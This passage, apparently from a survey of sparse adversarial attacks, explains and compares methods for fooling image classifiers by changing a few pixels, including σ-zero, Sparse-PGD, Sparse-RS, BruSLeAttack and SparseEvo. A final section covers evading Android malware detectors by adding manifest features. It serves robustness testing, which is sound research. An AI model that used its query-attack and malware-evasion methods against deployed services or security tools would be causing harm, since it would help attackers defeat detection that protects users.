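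The last network was trained on Sparse-PGD's own attacks. Its robust accuracy is about 82% under gradient attacks alone, but random search lowers it to 61.8%. This is gradient masking, where a model's gradients lead an attack away from errors that exist. On this network and a related one, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the gradient tends to rank candidate pixels in reverse order of their true effect. Sparse-AutoAttack, a standard test covered in a later section, therefore combines both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS.

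The advantage of gradients is speed. With fewer than about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD did far better than random search on every network except the l0-trained one, so it is practical to use during training. Each version of Sparse-PGD took 42 to 45 minutes to attack 1,000 images on the l0-trained network using one V100 graphics card, compared with 59 minutes for Sparse-RS, 92 for SparseFool and 750 for PGD0.

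Sparse-PGD can also confine changes to rows, columns, patches or other shapes. It then keeps a score for each position where it can place the shape, instead of for each pixel. When the attacks could change one row of a CIFAR-10 image, the ordinary network's robust accuracy was 1.0% under Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient and 22.5% under a version of Sparse-RS adapted to rows. With one 5 x 5 patch, the figures were 1.7% and 7.5%.

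### σ-zero: replace the count with a smooth function

PGD0 and Sparse-PGD need to know k in advance. σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, looks for the fewest changes instead. The plain l0 count is no help to a gradient method, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a component moves and stays flat afterwards. σ-zero therefore uses a smooth approximation:

> smooth count = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + s), with s = 0.001

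The derivative of each term determines how strongly the attack pulls that change back towards zero.

| Size of the change | Counts as | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smooth l0 penalty counts each large change as almost one full change, but its gradient there is close to zero. Its gradient is about a thousand times larger for small changes, so the attack tends to remove them and leave the large ones in place. An l1 penalty has a gradient of the same size for every change, so it also shrinks the large changes that cause the error.

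For an input with n components, σ-zero minimises

> max(margin, 0) + 1 (if the model is still right) + smooth count / n

The last term is always below 1, so the total is below 1 for any input that fools the model and at least 1 for any input that doesn't. Fooling the model with 3,000 changes scores better than not fooling it, and fooling it with 20 changes scores better still. σ-zero therefore doesn't need the constant c that Carlini and Wagner's attack has to search for.

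The added 1 doesn't affect the gradient. While the model classifies the input correctly, most of the gradient comes from the margin. Once the model misclassifies the input, the first term is zero and the attack only has to reduce the count. The attack therefore alternates between causing an error and removing changes.

It starts with no changes, a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3, and repeats these steps, 1,000 times in the main experiments:

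1. Compute the gradient of the total and divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that the steepest component has a gradient of 1 or −1.
2. Move each component against its gradient, by η times the scaled entry, and clip to the allowed range.
3. Reset every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. Reduce η slightly, following a cosine curve.
5. If the model is wrong, raise τ by 0.01η. If it is right, lower τ by the same amount.
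6. If the model is wrong and the number of changes is the lowest so far, save the result.

In the first round, the component with the steepest gradient can move across its whole range. The threshold then resets every component that moved by less than 0.3, including all those whose gradient is less than 30% as steep.

The next table shows a later round, when η has fallen to 0.1, τ is 0.3, and three changes fool the model. In this round, the gradient comes only from the count.

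| Change before | Scaled gradient | After the step | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0 |

If the model still misclassifies the input, the attack has saved one change and raises τ to 0.301. If the model classifies it correctly again, the attack lowers τ to 0.299 and the margin guides the next step, which may bring back the third component or bring in another. Because the total number of changes can grow and shrink, a new component only has to move past τ in a single step. It doesn't have to replace an old one, as it does in PGD0.

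Like the weaker variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack, σ-zero chooses which components to remove by the size of their change, not by how much they contribute to the error. This rule does less harm in σ-zero because the attack can restore removed components later.

σ-zero also stops pushing once the margin drops below zero, so its results can lie very close to the boundary between two classes. Rounding may then restore the correct label, so the usual check after rounding matters more here.

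### Which parts of σ-zero matter

Cinà and colleagues switched off parts of the attack on two CIFAR-10 models and recorded the median number of channel values changed out of 3,072.

| Version | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
| Fixed threshold | 32 | 21 |
| No scaling of the gradient | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold and no scaling | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

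They conclude that every part is essential, but moving the threshold made almost no difference as long as the attack scaled its gradients. The attack does need a threshold, because without one the smooth count leaves nearly all components slightly changed, since nothing stops a component from moving away from zero. All versions use the smooth count, so the experiment doesn't show whether it works better than another penalty. The original labels the models C10 and C5, but the results for the full attack match those for C3 and C4 in the main comparison.

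### Elastic-net and SparseFool: l1 as a stand-in

The elastic-net attack minimises a mixture of the l1 and l2 sizes of the change. Cinà and colleagues observe that it scatters small changes across the image, because its l1 penalty reduces their size without necessarily reducing their number. On the l1-trained CIFAR-10 model C3, it eventually fooled the model on every image but had to change a median of 800 values. Within 50 changes it succeeded on 13.2% of images, nearly all of which the model had misclassified from the start.

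SparseFool approximates the boundary between classes by a flat surface near the image and looks for a change with a small l1 norm that crosses it. This fails when the boundary curves away from that surface. On C3, it succeeded on 58% of images, and the median number of changed values was 3,072, which is every value in the image. SparseFool doesn't enforce a limit on the number of changes, and Zhong and Liu report that its performance drops drastically if the tester cuts its results back to k changes.

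The number of pixels an attack changes depends on its algorithm as well as its norm. On most of the models that Duhme and colleagues tested, their l1 attack changed more pixels than the other algorithm did at p = 1.01, although using the l1 norm should have led to fewer changes.

### FMN, Brendel and Bethge, and VFGA

FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) adjusts its own limit as it runs, tightening it after it finds an error and loosening it otherwise. Its steps take little compute, and the same method works for several norms. Cinà and colleagues criticise it for not being specially adapted to the l0 count. It also depends on having enough steps. With no limit on the number of changes, its success rate on C3 fell from 100% to 44% when they reduced the steps from 1,000 to 100.

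The attack by Brendel and Bethge starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, far from the original, and follows the boundary between classes towards the original. Each step takes a lot of computation, and the attack often fails to find a starting point on its own. On the CIFAR-10 model C1, it produced an error on only 14.7% of images, but it always succeeded when the testers gave it a misclassified input to start from.

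VFGA (Voting Folded Gaussian Attack) is one of the attacks by Césaire and colleagues described in the section on saliency maps. These attacks choose components by their derivatives and test random step sizes. Testing many candidates at once takes a lot of memory. On ImageNet, VFGA needed more than the 40 GB available on the A100 graphics card, so Cinà and colleagues had to rerun it with fewer images at a time.

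### σ-zero against the other minimum-change attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested 18 models: two for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. They used the full test sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images for ImageNet, set each attack to 1,000 steps, and left its other settings at their defaults. All counts are of channel values, not pixels. In the table, C1 has l∞ training, C3 has l1 training and I1 is an ordinary ResNet-18.

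| Attack | Median changes, C1 | Median changes, C3 | Median changes, I1 | Seconds per image, C3 | Seconds per image, I1 | Memory, I1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 90 | 800 | 460 | 0.94 | 4.13 | 0.46 GB |
| VFGA | 24 | 51 | 14 | 0.32 | 1.22 | over 40 GB |
| FMN | 26 | 52 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.66 GB |
| Brendel and Bethge, given a start | 16 | 34 | 7 | 5.28 | 231.67 | 0.72 GB |
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 5 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.84 GB |

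On C3, the median number of changes falls from 52 with FMN to 32 with σ-zero, which takes less than twice as long to run. σ-zero's main advantage over Brendel and Bethge's attack is speed. Their medians on C3 are within two changes of each other, but Brendel and Bethge's attack takes 12 times as long as σ-zero on that model and nearly 200 times as long on I1.

That advantage depends partly on the number of steps. With only 100 steps, σ-zero still found an error for every image, but its median on C3 rose to 43, compared with 37 for Brendel and Bethge's attack. It also fell slightly behind on several other models, including C2 and C4, so 100 steps are too few to estimate the minimum accurately.

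The medians and success rates include images that a model misclassifies without any attack. Every attack therefore has a median of 0 on two of the ImageNet models, so the medians can't be used to compare attacks on those models. On C4, σ-zero succeeded on 55.4% of images within 24 changes, but the model had already misclassified 23.8% without an attack. Among the images that C4 had classified correctly, the success rate was about 41.5%.

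### Did σ-zero win 17 of 18 settings?

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, and write that it beats them "in 17 out of 18 configurations". They ran PGD0 and both versions of Sparse-PGD for 1,000 steps, and gave Sparse-RS 2,000 because it doesn't compute gradients. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it met the budget.

The main table for MNIST and CIFAR-10 happens to have 18 combinations of model and budget, and σ-zero leads or ties in 14. These are the other four:

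| Model | Budget (channel values) | σ-zero | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 (MNIST) | 24 | 98.11% | 98.92%, Sparse-RS |
| C4 (CIFAR-10) | 24 | 55.69% | 55.89%, Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
| C4 (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 82.72% | 84.64%, Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
| C4 (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 99.07% | 99.56%, Sparse-PGD, unprojected |

The claim is probably about the number of models, since the text gives C4 as the only exception, but it leaves out M2 and four narrow losses on other CIFAR-10 models in the appendix. σ-zero leads or ties in 40 of the 48 combinations of model and budget across all 18 models, and it never trails by more than two points. On ImageNet it leads in all 12 combinations, often by a wide margin. On I3, for example, it succeeded on 97.7% of images with 100 changes, compared with 85.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 69.1% for Sparse-RS.

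More steps help Sparse-RS most when few changes are allowed. When Cinà and colleagues gave every attack five times as many steps on C1 with 24 changes, the success rate of Sparse-RS rose from 72.5% to 82.9%, overtaking σ-zero, which rose from 77.1% to 80.9%. The original comparison therefore shows which attack does best with a modest amount of computation, but a thorough test of robustness can use more.

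### Pixel budgets and newer attacks

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, under pixel budgets, σ-zero and PGD0 leave 1.8 to 5.8 times as many correctly classified images as Sparse-AutoAttack does on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench.

This may be partly because σ-zero's smooth count treats channels separately. Once an attack has changed a pixel's red value, changing its green value uses no more of a pixel budget, but σ-zero penalises it as much as changing a new pixel.

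Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a smooth count that avoids this problem. Their attack, ATOS, counts a group of components as

> 1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the group) / 2σ²)

where σ controls the smoothing. If the three channels of a pixel form a group and σ is 0.1, changing one channel by 0.5 and changing all three by 0.5 both count as almost exactly 1. Overlapping groups of neighbouring pixels make the attack favour connected regions. Heshmati and colleagues report fewer and more connected changes than earlier methods, and a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The success rate is weak evidence, because an attack without a fixed budget can keep adding changes until the model fails.

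*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces the newest competing attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). At each step, GRS swaps some of the changed pixels for new ones. It uses the gradient to weight the random choice of swaps, and the gradient's signs to set each new pixel's colour. It then runs the model and keeps the swap only if the attack's loss improves, whereas Sparse-PGD accepts every step.

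A simplified calculation in the same paper shows why this check matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack with k = 20 succeeds once its set contains 10 of them. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every step, each set it tries has at most a one in 70 million chance of success. If the attack instead makes random swaps and keeps only those that help, it succeeds after about 300 steps on average. In the experiments on real networks, the percentage of images still classified correctly was 9 to 29 points higher when GRS accepted every swap.

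The gradient is still useful for choosing colours. On the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, the colour chosen using the gradient was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. GRS follows the gradient only loosely when it adds pixels and more closely when it removes them, which is consistent with the measurements in the section on saliency maps.

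The study that proposed GRS compared it with Sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was stronger or within one percentage point in 17, and its advantage was statistically significant in eight. On CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than Sparse-AutoAttack's three attacks run in full. Independent tests would be needed to confirm these results, as well as those for σ-zero and Sparse-PGD, each of which did best in its developers' own comparison.

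### Choosing an attack

To measure the success rate at every limit k, a tester can start with σ-zero at 1,000 steps or more, since one run covers them all. The tester can also run Brendel and Bethge's attack on a small sample, from a misclassified starting point, to check whether σ-zero missed smaller sets of changes.

For a fixed feature budget, it makes sense to run Sparse-RS and unprojected Sparse-PGD alongside σ-zero, since both beat it on some models. The tester should count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. σ-zero's adversarial examples are also valid under a pixel budget if they change at most k pixels, but using them to measure robustness under that budget may greatly overstate it.

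When the number of changed pixels is limited to a fixed maximum, the established choice is to use both versions of Sparse-PGD together with Sparse-RS. GRS is a promising addition and might eventually replace all three. If there is time for only a few dozen steps per image, Sparse-PGD is the best supported option. It also handles patches and rows.

Gradient attacks alone are not enough to test the robustness of a model adversarially trained against sparse attacks, because random search can find many errors that they miss.

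PGD0, elastic-net and SparseFool are mainly useful for reproducing older figures. If a paper reports robustness only against these attacks, its model needs retesting.

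## Attacks that use only the model's answers

A trial-and-error attack picks k pixels, gives them colours from the allowed range and runs the model on the result. Every image it builds changes at most k pixels, so it doesn't need PGD0's projection back to k pixels.

The effort such an attack takes is measured in queries, or runs of the model. An outside attacker may have to pay for each query. A service could also detect the attack from a long series of similar images, as Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) note in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*. Testers who own the model face neither problem, but their queries still take computing time.

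### CornerSearch: rank single changes, then combine them

Croce and Hein published CornerSearch in 2019. It looks for the fewest changed pixels and uses only the logits:

1. Set each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours and run the model on every result. Stop if any of them causes an error.
2. For each wrong class, rank these single-pixel changes by how far they raise its logit relative to the true class's. Make one more ranking for the strongest wrong class, whichever that is.
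3. Draw k changes at random from the top N of a ranking and apply them together.
4. Test 1,000 such combinations from each ranking, starting with k = 2. Raise k by one until an error appears or k reaches 50.

In step 3, the probability of drawing the change in place i is

> (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the top change has a probability of 1.99% and the last one 0.01%. Three quarters of the draws come from the top half of the list.

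Each draw is independent of the others, so the model can process many combinations at once and a bad early choice can't limit later ones. But the ranking is based on testing one pixel at a time. Two pixels that cause an error only in combination may both rank outside the top 100, in which case CornerSearch never tries them together.

On a CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.56% of images. It changed 2.75 pixels on average, compared with 16.55 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 54.5 for JSMA.

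CornerSearch's first stage is the exhaustive one-pixel test from the section on one-pixel attacks, so it doesn't scale to large images. On a 224 x 224 image, this stage takes 401,408 queries before the attack tries changing two pixels together. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool, but it changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool.

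### Sparse-RS: swap some pixels and keep what helps

The random search of Croce and colleagues, Sparse-RS, skips the ranking. For an untargeted attack with a pixel budget, it works as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour. Run the model and record the margin.
2. Restore some of the k pixels to their original colours.
3. Replace them with the same number of pixels from outside the current set, each in a random extreme colour.
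4. Run the model again. If the margin is lower than before, keep the new set. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
5. Stop if the margin is negative or the queries have run out. If not, repeat from step 2.

The share of pixels swapped in step 2 shrinks on a fixed schedule. On ImageNet, with k = 150 and a limit of 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack swaps 22 or 23 pixels at a time during the first 50 iterations, 11 during the next 150, and two after iteration 8,000.

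With k = 3, the schedule always rounds to one pixel. Here are two iterations with invented margins.

| | Changed pixels (column, row) | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 7) red, (20, 11) white, (9, 30) blue | 1.4 | |
| Iteration 1 | (4, 7) red, **(15, 16) green**, (9, 30) blue | 0.9 | keep |
| Iteration 2 | **(2, 25) black**, (15, 16) green, (9, 30) blue | 1.1 | discard |

The second swap gives a lower margin than the starting set but a higher one than the current set, so the attack returns to the result of iteration 1. Each iteration uses one query.

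Pixels that stay in the set also keep their colours. If the search has found a useful pixel but given it the wrong colour, it has to drop that pixel and later draw it again by chance to change the colour, which is unlikely on a large image.

### Why random swaps need so few queries

Croce and colleagues analysed a linear score whose d components can each take only two values. Suppose that m of the components count as useful to the attacker, and that the current set of k already contains i of them. A random swap removes a useless component with probability (k − i)/k and brings in a useful one with probability (m − i)/(d − k). The expected number of queries until the next improvement is therefore

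> k(d − k) / ((k − i)(m − i))

Summing this from i = 0 to k − 1 gives the expected number of queries needed to fill the whole set with useful components. With d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 5,000, this is below 9,000, compared with about 150,000 for measuring every component separately.

The method needs fewer queries because it accepts any 50 of the best 5,000 components instead of requiring the best 50. If an attack succeeds only with a few particular components, m is small and the advantage disappears. The calculation also ignores interactions between components, so it explains why the method can be fast but doesn't predict how many queries the method needs on neural networks.

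### The ImageNet experiment

Croce and colleagues attacked two ordinary networks, a VGG and a ResNet-50, on 500 ImageNet validation images. Sparse-RS could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the robust error with 50 changed pixels.

| Attack | What it uses | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE | gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| PGD0 | gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD0 with estimated gradients | scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
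| CornerSearch | scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |

JSMA-CE is a simplified version of JSMA that changes the pixel with the largest loss gradient at each step. CornerSearch ran on only 100 images because it needed about 600,000 queries per image.

These robust errors include the roughly one quarter of images that the networks misclassified without any attack. On the images classified correctly, Sparse-RS succeeded 97.6% of the time on VGG and 94.6% on ResNet-50. JSMA-CE's success rate, calculated the same way, was only about 23%.

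The median number of queries per image was 88 on VGG and 150 on ResNet-50, but a minority of hard images raised the means to 737 and 1,176. When the attacks could change up to 150 pixels, they all succeeded, and the medians fell to 25 and 49.

The 2022 paper claims that untargeted Sparse-RS beats "all black-box and even all white-box attacks". That was true of the attacks tested, but the lead was sometimes narrow. With 50 channel values, Sparse-RS reached robust errors of 92.8% and 88.8%, compared with 89.6% and 87.2% for PDPGD, the best gradient attack tested. Sparse-RS probably used more computation than PDPGD, which took only 1,000 steps, even though a gradient step takes more computation than a query.

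In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 that could change up to 150 channel values, however, PDPGD already did better than Sparse-RS. It reached the chosen label on 94.2% of images, compared with 80.0% for Sparse-RS with 100,000 queries.

Later gradient attacks reversed the untargeted result in most tests with feature budgets, and σ-zero usually did best. Results with pixel budgets have been more even. In the 20-pixel comparison described earlier, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS each did better on two of the five networks and tied on the fifth.

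Sparse-RS can also place a patch, using four out of five queries to change the patch's content and the fifth to move it. With 20 x 20 patches and 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 87.8% of images on VGG and 79.5% on ResNet-50, but a white-box attack did better, at 98.3% and 82.2%. A patch attack mostly adjusts colours, which gradient methods handle better than choosing positions.

### Models whose gradients are missing or misleading

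Some models' gradients are impractical to compute even for a tester with full access. Schott and colleagues built two MNIST classifiers that run a long optimisation to fit a generative model to the image before giving a label. Differentiating through this optimisation takes too much computation, so they tested the classifiers with search attacks. Their pointwise attack, described below, changed up to 12 pixels and produced robust errors of 31% and 23%. Croce and colleagues raised these to 55% and 51% with Sparse-RS on 100 images, using five restarts of 10,000 queries.

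Search also reveals gradient masking. On the l∞-trained MNIST network of Croce and Hein, the gradient attacks PGD0, with 15 pixels, and SparseFool left robust accuracies of 60.0% and 96.0%. The pointwise attack left 1.6%, and CornerSearch left 0.0%. Testing with only the two gradient attacks would have made a completely vulnerable network look fairly robust.

### BruSLeAttack: remember which pixels mattered

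*BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) keeps a record of rejected swaps, information that Sparse-RS discards. Like Sparse-RS, it needs the model's scores, but it makes two main changes to the search.

First, the attack fixes the colours in advance. It draws one random image in which every pixel has an extreme colour, then chooses only which k pixels to copy from it. This makes the search space smaller, because each pixel has one possible new colour instead of eight, but if the fixed colour of an important pixel is harmless, the attack can't try another.

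The attack also gives every pixel a weight based on how often the pixel has been in the set and how often removing it did not lower the loss. Pixels with a high weight are more likely to stay. When the attack draws replacements, it favours pixels whose new colour differs most from the original. As in Sparse-RS, it keeps a new set only if the loss falls.

The next table gives success rates on ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly. ViT is a vision transformer.

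| Model and goal | Pixels | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 20 | 1,000 | 52.4% | 58.8% |
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 20 | 5,000 | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 100 | 5,000 | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| ResNet-50, chosen label | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50, chosen label | 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| ViT, any wrong label | 20 | 5,000 | 46.4% | 46.7% |
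| ViT, chosen label | 500 | 10,000 | 74.3% | 86.8% |

BruSLeAttack's advantage over Sparse-RS is largest in targeted attacks with a large pixel budget and few queries. With more queries, Sparse-RS nearly matches it on ResNet-50, and in untargeted attacks on the transformer the two are almost equal. The choice between them therefore matters more to an outside attacker than to a tester who can make many queries.

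When Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS the same kind of fixed colour image, its success rate with 500 pixels and 4,000 queries fell slightly, from 69.3% to 67.3%, so fixing the colours doesn't explain the gain. They credit the learned weights, but this version of Sparse-RS also lacked the preference for large colour differences, which could account for some or all of the gain.

BruSLeAttack and the one-pixel attack were each given 1,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. BruSLeAttack succeeded on 27.9% of images when changing one pixel and 86.4% when changing five, compared with 19.5% and 62.3% for the one-pixel attack. The one-pixel attack normally uses many more queries, so its figures here understate what it can do.

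Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, returns only some of its scores. In a demonstration on this service, BruSLeAttack produced the chosen label for every photograph by changing about 250 pixels, with at most 5,000 queries. Sparse-RS failed on four of the photographs. The demonstration shows that an attack can succeed with incomplete scores, but it used too few photographs to estimate a success rate.

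*GreedyPixel* (2025), a black-box attack that changes images pixel by pixel, uses BruSLeAttack as its sparse-attack baseline. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls BruSLeAttack the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks.

### The pointwise attack: restore one value at a time

Since a label doesn't show whether an attack is getting closer to an error, label-only attacks start from an image that the model already gets wrong and remove changes from it. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be the original with noise added. For a targeted attack, it is usually a photograph from the target class.

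The pointwise attack picks one channel value at random and resets it to the original. It keeps the reset if the label is still wrong and undoes it if the label becomes correct. This works well with many queries and small images. In Croce and Hein's tests, the attack with ten restarts changed a median of eight pixels on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, one more than CornerSearch in each case.

On large images, the method is far too slow for targeted attacks. A 224 x 224 photograph has 150,528 channel values, so 20,000 queries can reset at most 13% of them. A pixel counts as restored only when all three of its channels have their original values. If the resets fall at random, they restore only about 0.13³, or 0.2%, of the pixels, even if every reset succeeds. This estimate is very close to the result measured by Vo and colleagues, who found that the median image still had 99.75% of its pixels changed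 after 20,000 queries.

### SparseEvo: remove many changes at once

The attack proposed by Vo and colleagues, SparseEvo, tests whole sets of pixels. It describes each candidate by a list with one entry per pixel, where 1 means that the pixel takes its colour from the starting image and 0 means that it keeps its original colour. It holds ten such candidates and repeats these steps:

1. Choose two candidates at random and mix them, taking each entry from one or the other.
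2. Compare the mixture with the best candidate so far. Keep a 1 only where both have a 1.
3. Turn a small share of the remaining 1s into 0s.
4. Run the model on the resulting image. If it still has the wrong label and is closer to the original than the worst candidate, it takes that candidate's place.

Suppose the best candidate is 11101101 and the mixture is 10111101. Step 2 gives 10101101, and step 3 might turn this into 10100101. A single query then tests removing two of the best candidate's six changes. If the model's label is correct again, the attack discards the child.

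In SparseEvo, a child can change only pixels that the best candidate also changes. The method is good at shrinking the set of changed pixels but poor at correcting it, because it can't restore a pixel that the best candidate has dropped. It measures closeness by l2 distance, which Vo and colleagues found worked better than l1.

The table converts their median results into pixels.

| Data set and goal | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo |
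|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 200 | 8 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 2,000 | 805 | 26 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 2,000 | 80 | 40 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 20,000 | about 50,000 | about 380 |

Resetting several values per query improves the pointwise attack. But in 100 targeted ImageNet attacks with 20,000 queries, the best such version still changed 35% of the pixels on average, compared with 1% for SparseEvo.

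Label-only attacks designed for l2 limits adapt poorly to l0 limits. Vo and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump, which follows the boundary between classes, by reducing its changes to as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, the adapted attack still changed over 90% of the pixels after 20,000 queries, because each new step spreads changes across the whole image again.

Newer label-only attacks try to reduce the number of queries in other ways. *RLGPA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to guide the search. *SegPAR* (2026) extends sparse label-only attacks to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of an image, and organises its search around those classes. The paper describes itself as the first systematic study of that setting.

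### Are vision transformers harder to fool?

The evidence on one-pixel attacks came almost entirely from convolutional networks, and these experiments help fill that gap by also testing a transformer. With about 20 changed pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack fooled ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 72.4% of images and the transformer on 46.7%. With 100 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, the rates were 98.6% and 92.6%.

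Vo and colleagues suggest that the transformer benefits from combining information from the whole image even in its early layers. They compared only one transformer with two versions of ResNet-50, so other differences between the models could also be responsible.

The ranking also depends on the attack. In targeted SparseEvo attacks that could change up to 2% of the pixels, ResNet-50 kept 66.8% accuracy after 10,000 queries and the transformer kept 20%. After 20,000 queries, both models' accuracy was close to 2%. The difference at 10,000 queries came from how quickly the attack progressed, not from a lasting difference in robustness.

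### Do the attacks transfer to other models?

An attacker who can't query the target can prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that the target makes the same mistake. The 2026 paper *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* contrasts such transfer attacks with query-based attacks, which need repeated feedback from the target. The drawback of transfer attacks, according to *SegPAR*, is that the substitute must represent the target well.

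Croce and colleagues measured transfer between models for universal patches of 50 x 50 pixels that had to produce a chosen label on unseen images. When two gradient attacks built the patches on a ResNet, the patches succeeded on a VGG only 3.3% and 1.3% of the time. A version of Sparse-RS that queried the VGG directly succeeded 72.9% of the time.

The patch test is demanding because the same patch has to work on many images and produce one particular label. Changing freely chosen pixels in a single image to cause any error is easier, so the transfer rate for that kind of attack could be higher, and the patch result can't be used to estimate it.

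Sparse attacks may transfer poorly for two reasons. They change the few pixels to which the substitute model responds most strongly, and another model may respond more strongly to different ones. Most also stop as soon as the substitute makes a mistake, so a slightly different model may still classify the example correctly. An attacker could let a fixed-budget attack continue after the first error to push the substitute's margin further below zero.

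To measure transfer, a tester should use images that both models classify correctly and compare the attack with random colour changes to the same number of randomly chosen pixels. When many pixels may be changed, random changes alone can fool an ordinary network on some images, and those errors are not evidence of transfer.

A low transfer rate is not evidence of robustness either. One VGG almost never gave the attacker's chosen label when the patch was transferred from another model, but it gave that label for nearly three quarters of the images once the attacker could query it.

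## Malware features, words and sensor readings

Changing the colours of k pixels always produces another valid image, so the attacks described so far only have to change at most k pixels and keep their values within the allowed range. Programs, sentences and database records have to follow rules to be valid, so an attack on them must satisfy those rules as well as the limit on the number of changes.

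| Input | Component | Possible change | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| App features | one yes-or-no feature | usually only from no to yes | the program still works |
| Text | one word | another word from a list | the meaning and grammar |
| Table | one field | another value of the right type | the rules that link fields |
| Image in a chip's memory | one channel value | one flipped bit | nothing further |

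### Malware detectors with yes-or-no features

Many Android malware detectors describe an app by a long list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature the app has. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues attacked detectors trained on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. DREBIN has 545,333 features, including the permissions an app requests and the network addresses in its code.

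The attack may only add features, changing zeros to ones, because removing a feature could break the program. It may add at most 20, all from the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions. The paper states the limit of 20 as an l1 norm, which equals the l0 count here because each change has size 1.

Twenty features are 0.004% of the full list, but the average malicious app has only 62, so the attack can increase its feature count by about a third, to 82. Grosse and colleagues chose k = 20 to keep the average app's count within the usual range, and a quarter of malicious apps already have more than 83 features.

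The add-only rule can raise the number of changes an attacker needs. Suppose a linear detector flags an app when its score is above zero, and an app scores 3.5. One of its features contributes 3 to that score, and the attacker could add three features that the app lacks, with weights of −2, −1.2 and −0.8. Removing the feature that contributes 3 and adding the one with weight −2 would lower the score to −1.5 with two changes. If the attacker can only add features, all three are needed, and the score falls to −0.5.

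The attack is a white-box adaptation of JSMA. In each round, it adds the permitted feature with the largest derivative of the "harmless" probability, chosen from those the app lacks. It stops if no derivative is positive. Because it uses probabilities instead of logits, it doesn't need JSMA's search over pairs. Each step covers the feature's whole range, so the derivative can mispredict the step's effect, as it does for pixels.

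Grosse and colleagues tested 35 detectors, which differed in network size and the share of malware in the training data. Depending on the detector, 35% to 84% of the malware it had caught before the attack evaded it afterwards, with an average of 10.5 to 17.8 added features. The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 50%, but its table lists three detectors with lower rates. The published version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), reports a rate of 63% for its classifier.

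When Grosse and colleagues trained detectors on manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose to as much as 99%. They attribute this to each remaining feature having more influence on the output. The same effect made the concentrated linear model in the section on rules easy to fool.

### False alarms belong in the result

Malware authors want the detector to label their apps harmless, and gain nothing when it flags a harmless app. A detector that flags every app would therefore have perfect robust accuracy on malware but be useless. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a competition that ruled out such detectors by requiring each one to flag at most 1% of harmless apps before the organisers measured its robustness. The organisers then attacked each detector by changing up to 25, 50 or 100 of about 1.46 million features, and the attacker could see the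 detector's confidence scores.

Only two of the detectors in the 2016 results meet the same limit, flagging fewer than 1% of harmless apps, and the attack succeeded on 78% and 75% of the malware they had caught. The detector against which the attack succeeded only 35% of the time exceeds the limit, flagging 5.8% of harmless apps.

The add-only rule also allows a guarantee that has no counterpart for images. If a linear detector has no negative weights, adding features can never lower its score. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) build a neural network with the same property, called monotonicity. The network converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position, which an added feature can never lower. It then combines these values with non-negative weights.

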